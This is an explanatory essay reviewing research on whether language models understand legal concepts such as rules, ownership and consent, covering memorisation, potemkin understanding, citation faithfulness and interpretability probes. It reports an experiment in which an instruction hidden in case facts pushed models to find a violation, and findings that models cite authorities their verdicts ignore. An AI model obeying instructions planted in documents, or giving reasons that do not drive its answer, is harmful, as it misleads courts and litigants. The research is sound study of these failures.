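Judge Newsom's questions about "landscaping" are an example of *generative interpretation*, the use of language models to interpret legal texts. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that the method is not ready for judges to use, for two reasons. The first is what they call a *reliability gap*, in which small changes to the prompt or the model's settings can reverse the result. They compare this to surveying one person with questions made up on the spot.

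The second is an *epistemic gap*, meaning that even a perfectly repeatable answer may measure the wrong thing. Grimmelman and colleagues add that a judge's opinion has authority because it sets out the reasoning that led to the decision. A model can produce an equally persuasive opinion without following the reasoning it sets out.

One reply to the first objection is to measure the variability and allow for it. Posner and Saran accept that 200 runs of a model are not like 200 judges, and they use the runs to find the model's average response and how it changes with the facts. They also reworded the prompt for GPT-5, telling it that it was in an experiment and instructing it to consider sympathy directly. GPT-5 still gave the expected answer every time.

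When a model is less steady, a court could ask it the same question in many wordings and look at how the answers divide. But someone has to choose the wordings, and each side in a lawsuit would prefer those that help its case. Arbel and Hoffman (2026) suggest in *Generative Gap Filling* that the parties to a contract name a model in advance, as they already name the state whose law will apply. This would stop either side from choosing a favourable model after a dispute begins, but the clause would also have to fix the prompt to stop them from choosing a favourable wording.

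Arbel and Hoffman also answer the second objection with an experiment. Their critics argued that no test can show whether a model interprets a text correctly, because there is no independent record of the right answer. Arbel and Hoffman took a real contract and hid a term the parties had agreed on, which served as the right answer. They described a situation in which the term would matter and asked people and models to predict the hidden term.

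Models asked to predict a hidden contract term from the rest of the contract were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers and about half for lay people. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other terms to favour one side, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, which is evidence that they were sensitive to those terms. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal but only about 60% accurate when it was unusual, so much of their success came from knowing what such contracts usually provide.

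That answers the epistemic objection for missing contract terms, where the parties wrote down an answer, but not for "landscaping", where no hidden clause specifies whether a trampoline counts. The closest thing to a right answer is how ordinary people use the word, so the test has to compare models' answers with a survey.

Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, made such a comparison for the word "vehicle". He had GPT-4o play 2,835 people with the same demographic profiles as the participants in a 2020 survey, and found no statistically significant difference between the distributions of the model's answers and the participants' answers. This result is more favourable than the moderate correlations that Purushothama and colleagues found, but it covers far fewer terms. The survey was also four years old when OpenAI released GPT-4o, so the model may have been recalling published results.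 A new survey about a different word would rule out that possibility.

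## Understanding a concept or recalling examples of it

The survey about the word "vehicle" and the story about the clerk who sells a camera as a bicycle were published years before the models that reproduced their results. A model may therefore answer well because its training data included these questions and what people said about them, without any general grasp of vehicles or consent. The difference matters to anyone with a new dispute, because nobody has published an answer to that dispute.

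### What models remember

Models remember published tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) covers 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models recalled the questions accurately, could score the answers, and could adjust their own answers to reach a target score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that models' accuracy on benchmark questions fell when the wording changed, most sharply in the subjects where the questions were most likely to have been in the training data. It also distinguishes verbatim memory, which researchers can get around by rewording the question, from distributed memory, which they can detect only with genuinely new material.

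But a model trained on descriptions of an experiment will not necessarily reproduce its results. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 classic experiments on human behaviour and ran them on ten models. The models matched the human findings only partly and inconsistently, although their training data very probably included descriptions of such well-known studies. When a model does answer as people do, memory is only one possible explanation.

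### The argument for mastery

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, argue that some models have a general ability to apply rules. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone who has mastered a concept can apply it to new cases, changes their answer when a relevant fact changes, keeps it when an irrelevant detail changes, and can still apply the concept when the conditions for answering change, such as the time available.
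2. Someone who only remembers published examples would not do all of this.
3. Models do it, at least when they judge whether someone has broken a rule.
4. Their answers therefore reflect more than memory.

The second and third abilities in the first premise are sensitivity and invariance. Nunes and colleagues leave out agreement with people because they consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for mastery.

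The second premise is the most doubtful. A model trained on many discussions of guide dogs in restaurants might handle any similar story but be unable to apply an unfamiliar rule. It would be doing more than reciting, but it would not have mastered the concept.

Nunes and colleagues ran five experiments on 13 models. Each vignette states a rule and its purpose, then describes someone who violates the rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither, as in the household that bans shoes. The table shows a restaurant's ban on dogs, meant to keep out disruptive pets.

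| Violates the wording? | Violates the purpose? | Published vignette | New vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Joe brings his unruly dog | Vicky brings her noisy dog |
| Yes | No | Derek, who is blind, brings his guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings his service dog |
| No | Yes | Bill brings his naughty monkey | Paula brings her squawking parrot |
| No | No | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with a friend |

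In the first experiment, 115 newly recruited people and four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B) rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the character in each vignette broke the rule. Each model took the test 240 times. Half the test was about bans on dogs and shoes, and half was about bans on vehicles in a park and on shooting wild animals. Each participant, and each run of a model, saw either the published vignettes or the new ones. Nunes and colleagues finished collecting answers in January 2025, and the latest training cut-off among the four models was May 2024.

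Wording and purpose both affected how people and every model rated the new vignettes as well as the published ones. This is good evidence against the simplest memory explanation, that models were repeating answers to vignettes they had read.

People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new vignettes than in the published ones, although Nunes and colleagues had matched the two sets and predicted the same results. Violating the wording raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the published vignettes and 2.78 in the new ones. The effect also fell in all four models, from between 3.1 and 4.2 points to between 2.6 and 3.5. Nunes and colleagues take this as a sign that the models responded to the same subtle difference between the vignettes as people did.

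That may be right, but the shift in people was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.036). The models' agreement is also weaker evidence because their training data overlap.

### How new the new vignettes were

The new vignettes change the wording of the old ones but keep the ban on dogs, the assistance dog and the other disruptive animal. "No vehicles in the park" has been a stock example in legal philosophy since H. L. A. Hart used it in 1958, so models' training data probably includes hundreds of discussions of it. The experiment therefore rules out memory of the exact text much better than it rules out memory drawn from many similar discussions.

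It also relies on the developers' cut-off dates, which *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that outsiders cannot always verify. Nunes and colleagues tested only these four models, all from 2024, before the new vignettes were online, and tested the other nine afterwards.

A harder test would use rules that nobody has written about. For example, an orbiting laboratory might ban glue to keep vapour off its sensors. One visitor brings a glue stick that gives off no vapour, and another brings nail varnish that does.

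### Instructions, deadlines and effort

In the second experiment, four newer and smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B) judged both sets of vignettes under four versions of the instructions, with the rating scale running in either direction. Wording and purpose still affected every model's ratings in every version. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's had a median of 0.91 and was never below 0.77. It was higher for the new vignettes than for the published ones, whereas one would expect the opposite if the models were relying on memory of the published results.

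However, changing the instructions or the scale altered how much weight the models gave to wording and purpose, though it never removed either effect.

The next two experiments concerned time pressure. In an earlier study, people who had to answer within four seconds relied more on a rule's purpose and less on its wording than people who had to wait 15 seconds. Violating the wording raised the share who thought the rule was broken by 48 percentage points under time pressure and 66 after the delay. Violating the purpose raised it by 39 points under time pressure and 24 after the delay.

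Nunes and colleagues gave models the same vignettes with a reminder that they had four seconds to answer or had to reflect for 15 seconds. The reminder doesn't affect how long a model takes, since the model answers with a single number either way. The reminder should therefore not change a model's answers if it has mastered the concept, but should shift them as people's answers shifted if the model is repeating published results.

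Only two of the eight models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B, showed no shift between the two reminders. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people. GPT-5 Mini and Qwen3 gave purpose more weight after the delay, the opposite of what people did. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus matched people only in part. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that violating the wording alone broke the rule 54% of the time under the four-second reminder and 70% under the other, but it showed no such change when only the purpose was violated.

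Nunes and colleagues call these results mixed and note that the shifts in the newer models often depended on the instructions. A shift in the opposite direction from people's is evidence that the model isn't answering from memory, but not that it has mastered the concept, because an irrelevant detail still affected its answer. Some of the instructions told the models that they were participants in a study, so the shifts may have come from the models imitating a person in a hurry.

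The last experiment varied how much the models could deliberate. Five models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judged the published vignettes at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Three showed no detectable change. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording about an eighth less weight at high effort than at low, and GPT-OSS-120B found more violations at low effort. Nunes and colleagues compare this to how fluent speakers apply a familiar concept without working it out. But a higher effort setting does not always produce more reasoning. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 produced visible reasoning for only three of 24 answers at high effort.

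A similar design for consent could vary whether a patient signs a form and whether she wants the treatment. One patient wants her teeth whitened and signs. Another signs a form she thinks is for a check-up. A third wants the whitening but hasn't told anyone, and a fourth neither wants it nor signs. The prompt would state what the law requires for consent. The researcher would then ask, in separate conversations, whether each patient consented and whether the dentist may go ahead. The second question would test the consequences of consent, which the rule experiments leave out.

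### Correct definitions and wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It begins with why exams work for people. An exam can cover only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

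Mancoridis and colleagues express this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible use of it as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S that no person can answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. In other words, for every interpretation f that a person might have:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

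A model might misunderstand the concept in ways no person would, so it could answer every question in S correctly and still have the wrong interpretation. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

The study used definitions as the first test of whether a model understood a concept. It covered 32 concepts and seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often the models then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

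| Task | Average error rate | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | 28% | 24% | 33% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | 29% | 52% |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the rate for the first task so that 100% would mean guessing, which gave the published figure of 55%. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that the doubling makes the results harder to read. But it halves the rates for all three tasks, although only the first had been doubled, and so makes the models look better at writing and editing than they were.

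The reply's other objections are stronger. People also memorise definitions that they cannot apply, and the study did not test any people on the same tasks. Some of the errors may also be disagreements. To test models on psychological biases, Mancoridis and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and took the majority view of three experts as the right answer. When deciding whether something was an example of a concept, models did worst on these biases.

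### Models that reject their own examples

A model might fail these tests because it has a wrong but stable idea of the concept. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then showed each model what it had written in a separate query and asked whether it was an example of the concept. A model with a stable idea should classify each item the same way both times, even if the idea is wrong.

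The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself about half the time, no better than guessing.

In another test, models wrote new questions about a concept, produced both correct and subtly wrong answers, and then graded them. Their grades conflicted with the kind of answer they had tried to write 31% of the time. o3-mini did slightly worse than average, so its score depended heavily on the test. Spotting a subtle error is probably harder than recognising an example, and a model can fail at it through carelessness as well as misunderstanding.

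The 32 concepts are 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. None is a legal concept, and ownership appears only in the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more because they own it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig come closest to a rerun on newer models, and their sources include a general benchmark with law questions. On their chance-corrected scale, the models scored 0.67 when judging *invalid* examples they had written, against 0.89 for valid ones. Together these scores correspond to a self-contradiction rate of 11%, the same as in 2025. The concepts and most of the models were different, so the matching rates do not show a lack of progress. Scores also varied widely between models. On the invalid examples, GPT-5 scored 0.91 and Mistral Large scored −0.44, which means that Mistral Large usually judged an example valid when it had written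 it to be invalid.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models recognise acceptable answers with how well they list them. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged candidate answers correctly 93% to 96% of the time on one type of problem, but scored 26 and 8 points lower, respectively, at listing the acceptable ones. Reasoning closed the gap when the model could work through an explicit rule. No one appears to have published a rerun of the original 32-concept test on the leading models of late 2026.

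### Knowing the law and applying it

Two benchmarks from November 2026 suggest a similar gap in law. *GPBam* (2026) tests whether models fail German public law exams because they don't know the law or because they can't apply it. Seven models scored only two to six points higher when given the provisions cited in the reference solution, and none cited even half of those provisions in its answer. Some models were better at reproducing statutes than at writing legal opinions, and for others it was the reverse. But German exams require a strict style of argument, so a low score may partly reflect poor style.

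*LegalScope* (2026) compares exam questions with real Chinese cases. Models cited plausible rules in fluent prose, but they often made a rule too broad, left out one of its conditions or added facts. A model could make the same kind of mistake with ownership, for instance by treating anyone who pays for a thing as its owner, even if the seller had no right to sell it.

A version of the potemkin test for ownership would have four steps:

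1. The model defines ownership under a stated set of rules.
2. It writes one story in which the person holding a thing owns it, and another in which that person has only borrowed it.
3. It changes one fact in each story so that someone else becomes the owner.
4. In new conversations, it reads each story without a label and answers who owns the thing and, separately, who may sell it.

Suppose the model writes a story in which Priya borrows a cello, then answers in the last step that Priya may sell it. If it also names the lender as the owner, it has been consistent about who owns the cello but has failed to link ownership to the power to sell. Someone other than the model should check that the stories fit the rules, because a model's answers could be consistent with a story that is wrong.

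### How GPT-4o passed one test and failed the other

Both studies tested GPT-4o. It responded to wording and purpose in new vignettes, but it contradicted itself on about a third of its own examples. Both results can be true, partly because the studies measure success differently.

Mancoridis and colleagues mark each answer right or wrong, while Nunes and colleagues look for differences between averages, which can appear even when many answers are wrong. Suppose a model judges correctly whether someone violated a rule's wording only 73% of the time. It will find a violation in 73% of the cases where there was one and 27% of the cases where there wasn't. Over 240 runs, that 46-point difference is unmistakable, even though more than a quarter of the answers are wrong. A correlation can also hide these errors, because it stays the same when every average moves towards the middle of the scale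 by the same proportion.

Random error is unlikely to be the main explanation for GPT-4o's results, because its ratings of each vignette varied only about half as much as people's. But Nunes and colleagues had first removed 62 of its 240 runs for failing an attention check. A graded rating also has no single right answer, so two people who give the guide dog a 3 and a 5 may both be applying the concept of a rule competently.

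The tasks also differ in what the model has to do. The vignettes state the rule and its purpose, so the model only has to compare the visitor with both. To write a haiku or construct a game, the model has to recall the conditions itself and satisfy all of them at once. It may miscount syllables and still understand what a haiku is.

Some failures of this kind can be corrected. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines models that can identify what someone in a story believes but fail to use this when answering other questions about the story. Better prompts or further training partly closed the gap, so in some cases the models already had the ability but didn't use it.

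Ownership is more like the haiku than the ban on dogs, because a model has to know many grounds for ownership and many consequences of it, and users rarely list them in the prompt. Success with the ban on dogs is therefore encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of whether a model will recognize that an heir may sell a canoe.

### When models agree with people about what is reasonable

The law often requires people to act reasonably without defining exactly what that means. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. Each model answered every question 20 times. About half of 500 human participants answered the same questions, and the rest gave the amount they considered ideal instead.

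Patel and colleagues conclude that models generally track human judgments. On some questions, such as how long a building project may overrun, the models' answers were statistically indistinguishable from people's. But the distributions differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, and some of the medians were far apart.

| Reasonable amount | People's median | Models' median |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
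| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Detention of an immigrant before deportation | 10 days | 90 days |

The models also agreed with each other far more than people did. Nearly all of them answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice. Patel and colleagues observe that the models treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

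They doubt that the models' training data contained such answers in the way it contained the minimum age of a U.S. senator. But the law supplies a number for some of the questions. California presumes that 24 hours' notice from a landlord is reasonable, and American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order. The models may have been recalling these figures, while most people had to rely on their sense of what is fair. If so, the models disagreed with people about detention because the models had more legal information.

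The models' answers also agreed slightly more with those of men, white people, older people and graduates than with those of other participants.

None of this measures consistency. A model that answers "24 hours" every time is highly stable across repeated trials, but Patel and colleagues gave it no facts that could justify a different answer. Tests that vary the facts may be most needed for flexible standards, since Posner and Saran found that GPT-4o's errors about the car accident occurred mostly under South Dakota's standard rather than Wyoming's rule.

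To test consistency, researchers could keep the question about the landlord and change the facts. If a pipe has burst and water is pouring into the flat below, a few minutes' notice may be reasonable. If the landlord only wants to measure the windows and the tenant works nights, 24 hours may be too little. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the colour of the front door, should not change the answer. If the tenant has agreed to let the landlord in this afternoon, a model that links consent to permission should answer that the landlord may enter then, whatever notice period it normally gives as reasonable.

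## Whether the concept a model names produces its verdict

Suppose a model answers that the landlord may enter this afternoon because the tenant consented. The explanation names the right concept, but the model may have answered "yes" for some other reason, such as the landlord's politeness, and then written an explanation that fits. In that case, it might have answered "yes" even if the tenant had refused.

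To check whether the concept a model names produces its verdict, researchers can change the stated legal basis and see whether the verdict changes. This works with any model. They can also look for the concept in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and alter it there. Outsiders can do this only with models they can download and run.

### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

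Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited But Not Consulted*, took the first approach with seven downloadable models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to reason step by step, name the legal authority it relied on and give a verdict. Then they kept the facts the same, swapped the authority in the prompt and had the model start again. They used "authority" loosely, to mean something different in each of their four datasets.

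| Dataset | What the model decides | What the researchers swapped | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether a state violated an article of the European Convention on Human Rights | The article, for example private life for torture | 31–66% |
| SCOTUS | Whether a U.S. Supreme Court case belongs to a given area of law | The area, for example criminal procedure for economic activity | 30–77% |
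| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given obligation | The obligation | 43–50% |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five legal holdings fills a gap in a court opinion | The name of the cited case, which became "Doe v. Roe" | 0–22% |

When the prompt required an authority, the models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their answers. This is easy when the question already contains the name, and most models repeated it in their first sentence. Sadhu and colleagues rightly conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it, because models named the authority almost every time, whether or not it affected the verdict.

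### How often the verdict should have changed

The gap between the two sets of percentages exaggerates the problem, because the correct verdict does not always change when the article is swapped. If a state violated neither the right to private life nor the ban on torture, "no violation" is correct for both. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the article also changes the question, which confounds the comparison.

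Only 12 of the 30 confidentiality agreements contained exactly one of the two obligations, so a perfect model would have changed its verdict in 40% of cases when asked about one instead of the other. The six models tested changed theirs slightly more often. Three of them changed their verdict in 8 of the 12 cases where they should have and, by subtraction, in 5 of the 18 where they should not have, so their verdicts depended on the obligation, but not reliably.

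Sadhu and colleagues also selected human rights and Supreme Court cases in which the correct answers differed, so every unchanged verdict was a mistake. Five models changed their verdicts in 21% to 53% of the human rights cases and 33% to 67% of the Supreme Court cases. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would change half the time.

These low rates are the audit's best evidence that verdicts often fail to follow the law in question, but a model could also produce them by misapplying the right article. Qwen3-8B gave the right verdict in 89% of the human rights cases it answered in the main sample. If it were equally accurate on both articles and its errors were independent, we would expect its verdict to change in about 80% of the selected cases. It changed in 48%, so ordinary mistakes probably don't explain the whole shortfall, unless the selected cases were harder.

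The other checks are less conclusive:

- *Rewording the question* changed 14% to 23% of the human rights verdicts, fewer than swapping the article did. Some of the changes after a swap may therefore be due to wording alone.
- *Replacing the article with a meaningless placeholder* changed 10% to 52% of the human rights verdicts, and for two models it changed more than a real article did. But states had violated the original article in half of the cases, so a model that sensibly found no violation of a meaningless article would change about half of its verdicts.
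- *Replacing the name of a precedent* leaves the question the same, and it changed few answers. The surrounding text may already have been enough to identify the right holding, in which case a lawyer wouldn't need the name either.

Each comparison used about 30 cases or fewer, so the rates are imprecise. Qwen3-8B's rate of 33% on the main pair of human rights articles has a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 52%.

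Sadhu and colleagues also hid an instruction in the facts of the human rights cases, directing the models to find a violation. The models gave the requested verdict 73% to 96% of the time, but this includes cases in which they would have found a violation anyway. The instruction reversed their earlier verdict in 19% to 41% of cases.

### When the verdict forms

A model might also settle on a verdict before it mentions any law. To test this, Sadhu and colleagues used a *logit lens*, which converts activations into the words the model is most likely to produce next. They applied it after each sentence of the reasoning and recorded which verdict the model favoured. They counted the model as committed from the first sentence after which that verdict no longer changed.

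No model committed to a verdict before naming the authority. But the test could hardly have detected an earlier commitment, because the models usually named the authority in their first sentence and the first measurement came at the end of that sentence. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

A verdict that researchers can decode halfway through a model's reasoning may not determine its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) distinguishes the final answer from the answer the model is about to mention. In an exploratory experiment, replacing the model's internal states strongly affected which candidate answer it mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention.

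The audit does not test whether the written reasoning produces the verdict, because the model wrote new reasoning after each swap. A more direct test would keep the question the same, change "the tenant agreed" to "the tenant refused" in the model's reasoning, and have the model continue from there. Sadhu and colleagues cite a study by Oleg Somov and colleagues that made similar changes to the intermediate steps of twelve models and found that the answers often stayed the same. Such a result can be hard to interpret, because if the original story says that the tenant agreed, a model that ignores the altered sentence may have gone back to the facts in the story.

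### How probes and sparse autoencoders work

Looking for consent in the activations avoids relying on what the model writes. As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A probe gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂, … are the activations, w₁, w₂, … are the weights, and b is a constant. To build a probe for consent, a researcher would collect stories in which a person consents and stories in which the person doesn't, then choose the weights that best separate the two groups. The researcher would then test the probe on new stories. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

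Each number in the list may help represent several things at once, which makes the list hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder translates the list into *features*. It calculates how strongly each of many thousands of possible features is present, keeps only a few of them, perhaps 100, and sets the rest to zero. It then rebuilds the original list from the features it kept, and training makes the rebuilt list as accurate as possible. Researchers can then check which texts activate each feature.

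### Reading legal factors

Zhang and Ashley used both tools to look for the 26 factors of trade-secret law, which are typical fact patterns that favour one side in a dispute. They tested only the factual side of the link, not the legal consequences. A language model wrote nearly 8,000 short passages, most of them built around one factor, and two other models checked the labels. A human check of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217.

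The probes had an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in all three models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B). AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random passage containing the factor higher than a random passage without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A single feature from a sparse autoencoder did almost as well. At the middle layer of each model, the best single feature for each factor averaged about 0.95, and the best five together averaged about 0.99. Five random features averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

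Zhang and Ashley also trained a classifier on the passages' text alone, without the models' activations. It counted single words and pairs of neighbouring words, giving more weight to rarer ones, and its scores were also nearly perfect. Three examples of a company without security measures involve biotech reagents, industrial chemicals and aerospace components, but all three mention a shared drive "with no access controls". A program that searched for those words would find the factor without representing anything about secrecy. The same procedure produced the training and test passages, so a classifier may score well on the test by recognising familiar phrases.

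The probes therefore show that the activations contain enough information to tell the passages apart, but not whether that information reflects the legal factor or only the words that usually express it. Zhang and Ashley suggest a harder test using passages that contain the familiar words but lack the factor, for example because someone other than the plaintiff takes the security measures.

Some of the features also seem too broad to capture the legal distinctions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature best predicted both whether someone *could* learn the information by taking the product apart and whether the defendant did so. It may respond to reverse engineering in general.

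In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined features that seemed to represent moral content. They used pairs of short phrases that differed in matters such as harm, honesty, consent or property, with and without the word "morally" at the end. The features responded mostly to that word and much less to what the phrases described. Similarly, a feature that seems to represent consent could just detect the word "consent".

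### Predicting an answer without controlling it

Even a probe that detects consent itself would not show that the model uses consent to reach its verdict, because the information the probe reads may have no effect on the answer.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims about social customs in particular countries. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia gives the host a present, and the prompt wrongly states that people there open gifts immediately. The researchers recorded whether the model resisted the claim and gave advice that fitted the real custom.

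In Qwen-3.5-27B, one feature predicted resistance to the false claim with an AUC of at least 0.83. The researchers then switched it on and off while the model wrote 200 answers. The model resisted the claim 46.2% of the time without intervention. Switching the feature off left that rate unchanged, and switching it on raised it to 49.5%. Switching on a random feature instead gave 46.0%, and the 3.5-point difference could be due to chance. The interventions did affect the model's output, since they changed the wording of most answers.

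In a different intervention, Arif and colleagues stopped Llama-3.1-8B from drawing on the false claim while it wrote its answer, and resistance rose from 18% to 58%. An answer can therefore depend heavily on information in the prompt even when a feature that predicts the answer has little influence on it. The two interventions involved different models, so the comparison is imperfect.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap when they asked Gemma 2 2B for facts about invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations along a direction that separated the two groups, the model made up more answers instead of fewer. A single direction both detected and controlled the model's behaviour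 on a simpler choice, how to format a piece of data.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) helps explain such gaps. The features its probe weighted most overlapped only weakly with those that affected the model's output. Removing features that belonged to both groups changed the output much more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe.

### Altering a feature within its normal range

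Researchers often test a feature by *steering*, or adding a large amount of it to the activations. If the answer changes, the feature can influence the model, but the model may not normally use it that way. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) illustrates this with a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Strong steering raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature to a high but normal value, only where the name appeared, changed the rate by 1.5 points. An extreme value in the same place raised it by 12 points.

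Che and Li recommend swapping the feature's value between matched prompts instead. For consent, the prompts could be two stories about an operation, one in which the patient agrees and one in which she refuses. *Installation* copies the feature's value from the first story into the second, and *removal* copies the second story's value into the first.

Suppose a model permits the operation 90% of the time when the patient agrees and 10% of the time when she refuses. If installation raises the second figure to 50%, the feature has reproduced half of the normal difference:

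(50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.5

Installing the unfamiliar-name feature reproduced 12% of the normal difference and removing it eliminated 7%, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. The method can also give a strong positive result. Che and Li tested a set of 147 features that help a very small model choose between "is" and "are", and installing and removing the set each accounted for about 95% of the difference.

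The two tests can give different results. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing a direction for unfamiliar names reproduced 89% of the difference, but removing it eliminated only 7%. Other parts of the model may carry the same information and compensate for the loss, so a small effect from removal is not proof that the model doesn't use the concept.

The test also has to measure the model's own answers. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) altered features linked to relations such as "dog" being a kind of "animal", but measured the effect only on their probe's output. As they acknowledge, this doesn't show that the features affect the words the model produces.

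### The closest study, on privacy

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, come closest to testing consent in this way. They trained probes on the activations of four models to distinguish appropriate disclosures, such as a doctor discussing a patient's diagnosis with a specialist, from inappropriate ones, such as the doctor discussing it with friends at a dinner party. The probes were nearly perfect, yet one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, disclosed private information in 42.5% of 200 role-plays. A probe trained on these invented scenarios also reached an AUC of up to 0.84 on a separate privacy benchmark. Comparing the probe with a word-based classifier would show how much of that result depended on familiar wording.

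Wang and colleagues then steered the model along separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing, which can include the person's permission. Steering only along the terms of sharing cut disclosures in their role-plays from 42.5% to 27.5%, but weaker steering along the same direction raised disclosures from 24.1% to 53.3% on a separate set of confidentiality scenarios.

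Steering Llama-3.1-8B along all three directions at once cut its disclosure rate in cases based on privacy law from 18% to zero. But it also cut the average helpfulness of the model's answers to ordinary requests unrelated to privacy from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.00, the lowest possible score. A model that can't write a useful answer will also disclose very little, so the result is weak evidence that the researchers had found the model's concept of privacy.

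### A test of consent in three fields

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether a model uses one internal representation of consent across several fields of law. Such a test could train a probe on contracts and then apply it to medicine and data protection. It would have four steps:

1. Write pairs of contract stories that differ in whether someone consents, and state in the prompt that agreement under threat does not count.
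2. Train a probe to separate the two kinds of story from the model's activations.
3. Test the probe, without retraining it, on stories about operations and about apps that collect personal data.
4. Swap the value of the probe's direction between matched stories, and ask about each legal consequence in a separate conversation.

The wording of the story pairs matters most. In one story, a dealer threatens the buyer but not the witness, and in the other, the dealer threatens the witness but not the buyer. The buyer signs in both. The two stories can contain the same words, so counting single words cannot separate them. A classifier that also uses word pairs might still separate them, so the researcher should train one on the contract stories and test it in the other two fields as well.

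Arif and colleagues showed that this kind of comparison can work. They trained a probe on a model's activations to predict whether the model would follow a true claim about a country's customs, then tested the probe on false claims. They also did the reverse. The probe's average AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across models and test directions. A probe given only the words of the prompt scored below 0.5 in both directions, so the activation probe's success did not come from wording alone.

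In the last step, the researcher would ask about several consequences, along with questions whose answers should not depend on consent. In the table, the app company is assumed to have no legal basis other than consent for using the data.

| Field | Answers that should change with consent | Answer that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Does the buyer have to pay? Does the seller have to deliver? | Did the seller own the car? |
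| Medicine | May the surgeon operate? Would the operation be a battery? | Is the surgeon licensed? |
| Data protection | May the company use the location data? Could a regulator fine it for using them? | Do the data identify a person? |

If adding the consent direction makes the model permit the operation but still call it a battery, the direction affects one consequence of consent but does not represent the whole concept. If adding it also makes the model say that an unlicensed surgeon has a licence, the direction probably represents a general tendency to approve, or the intervention has damaged the model.

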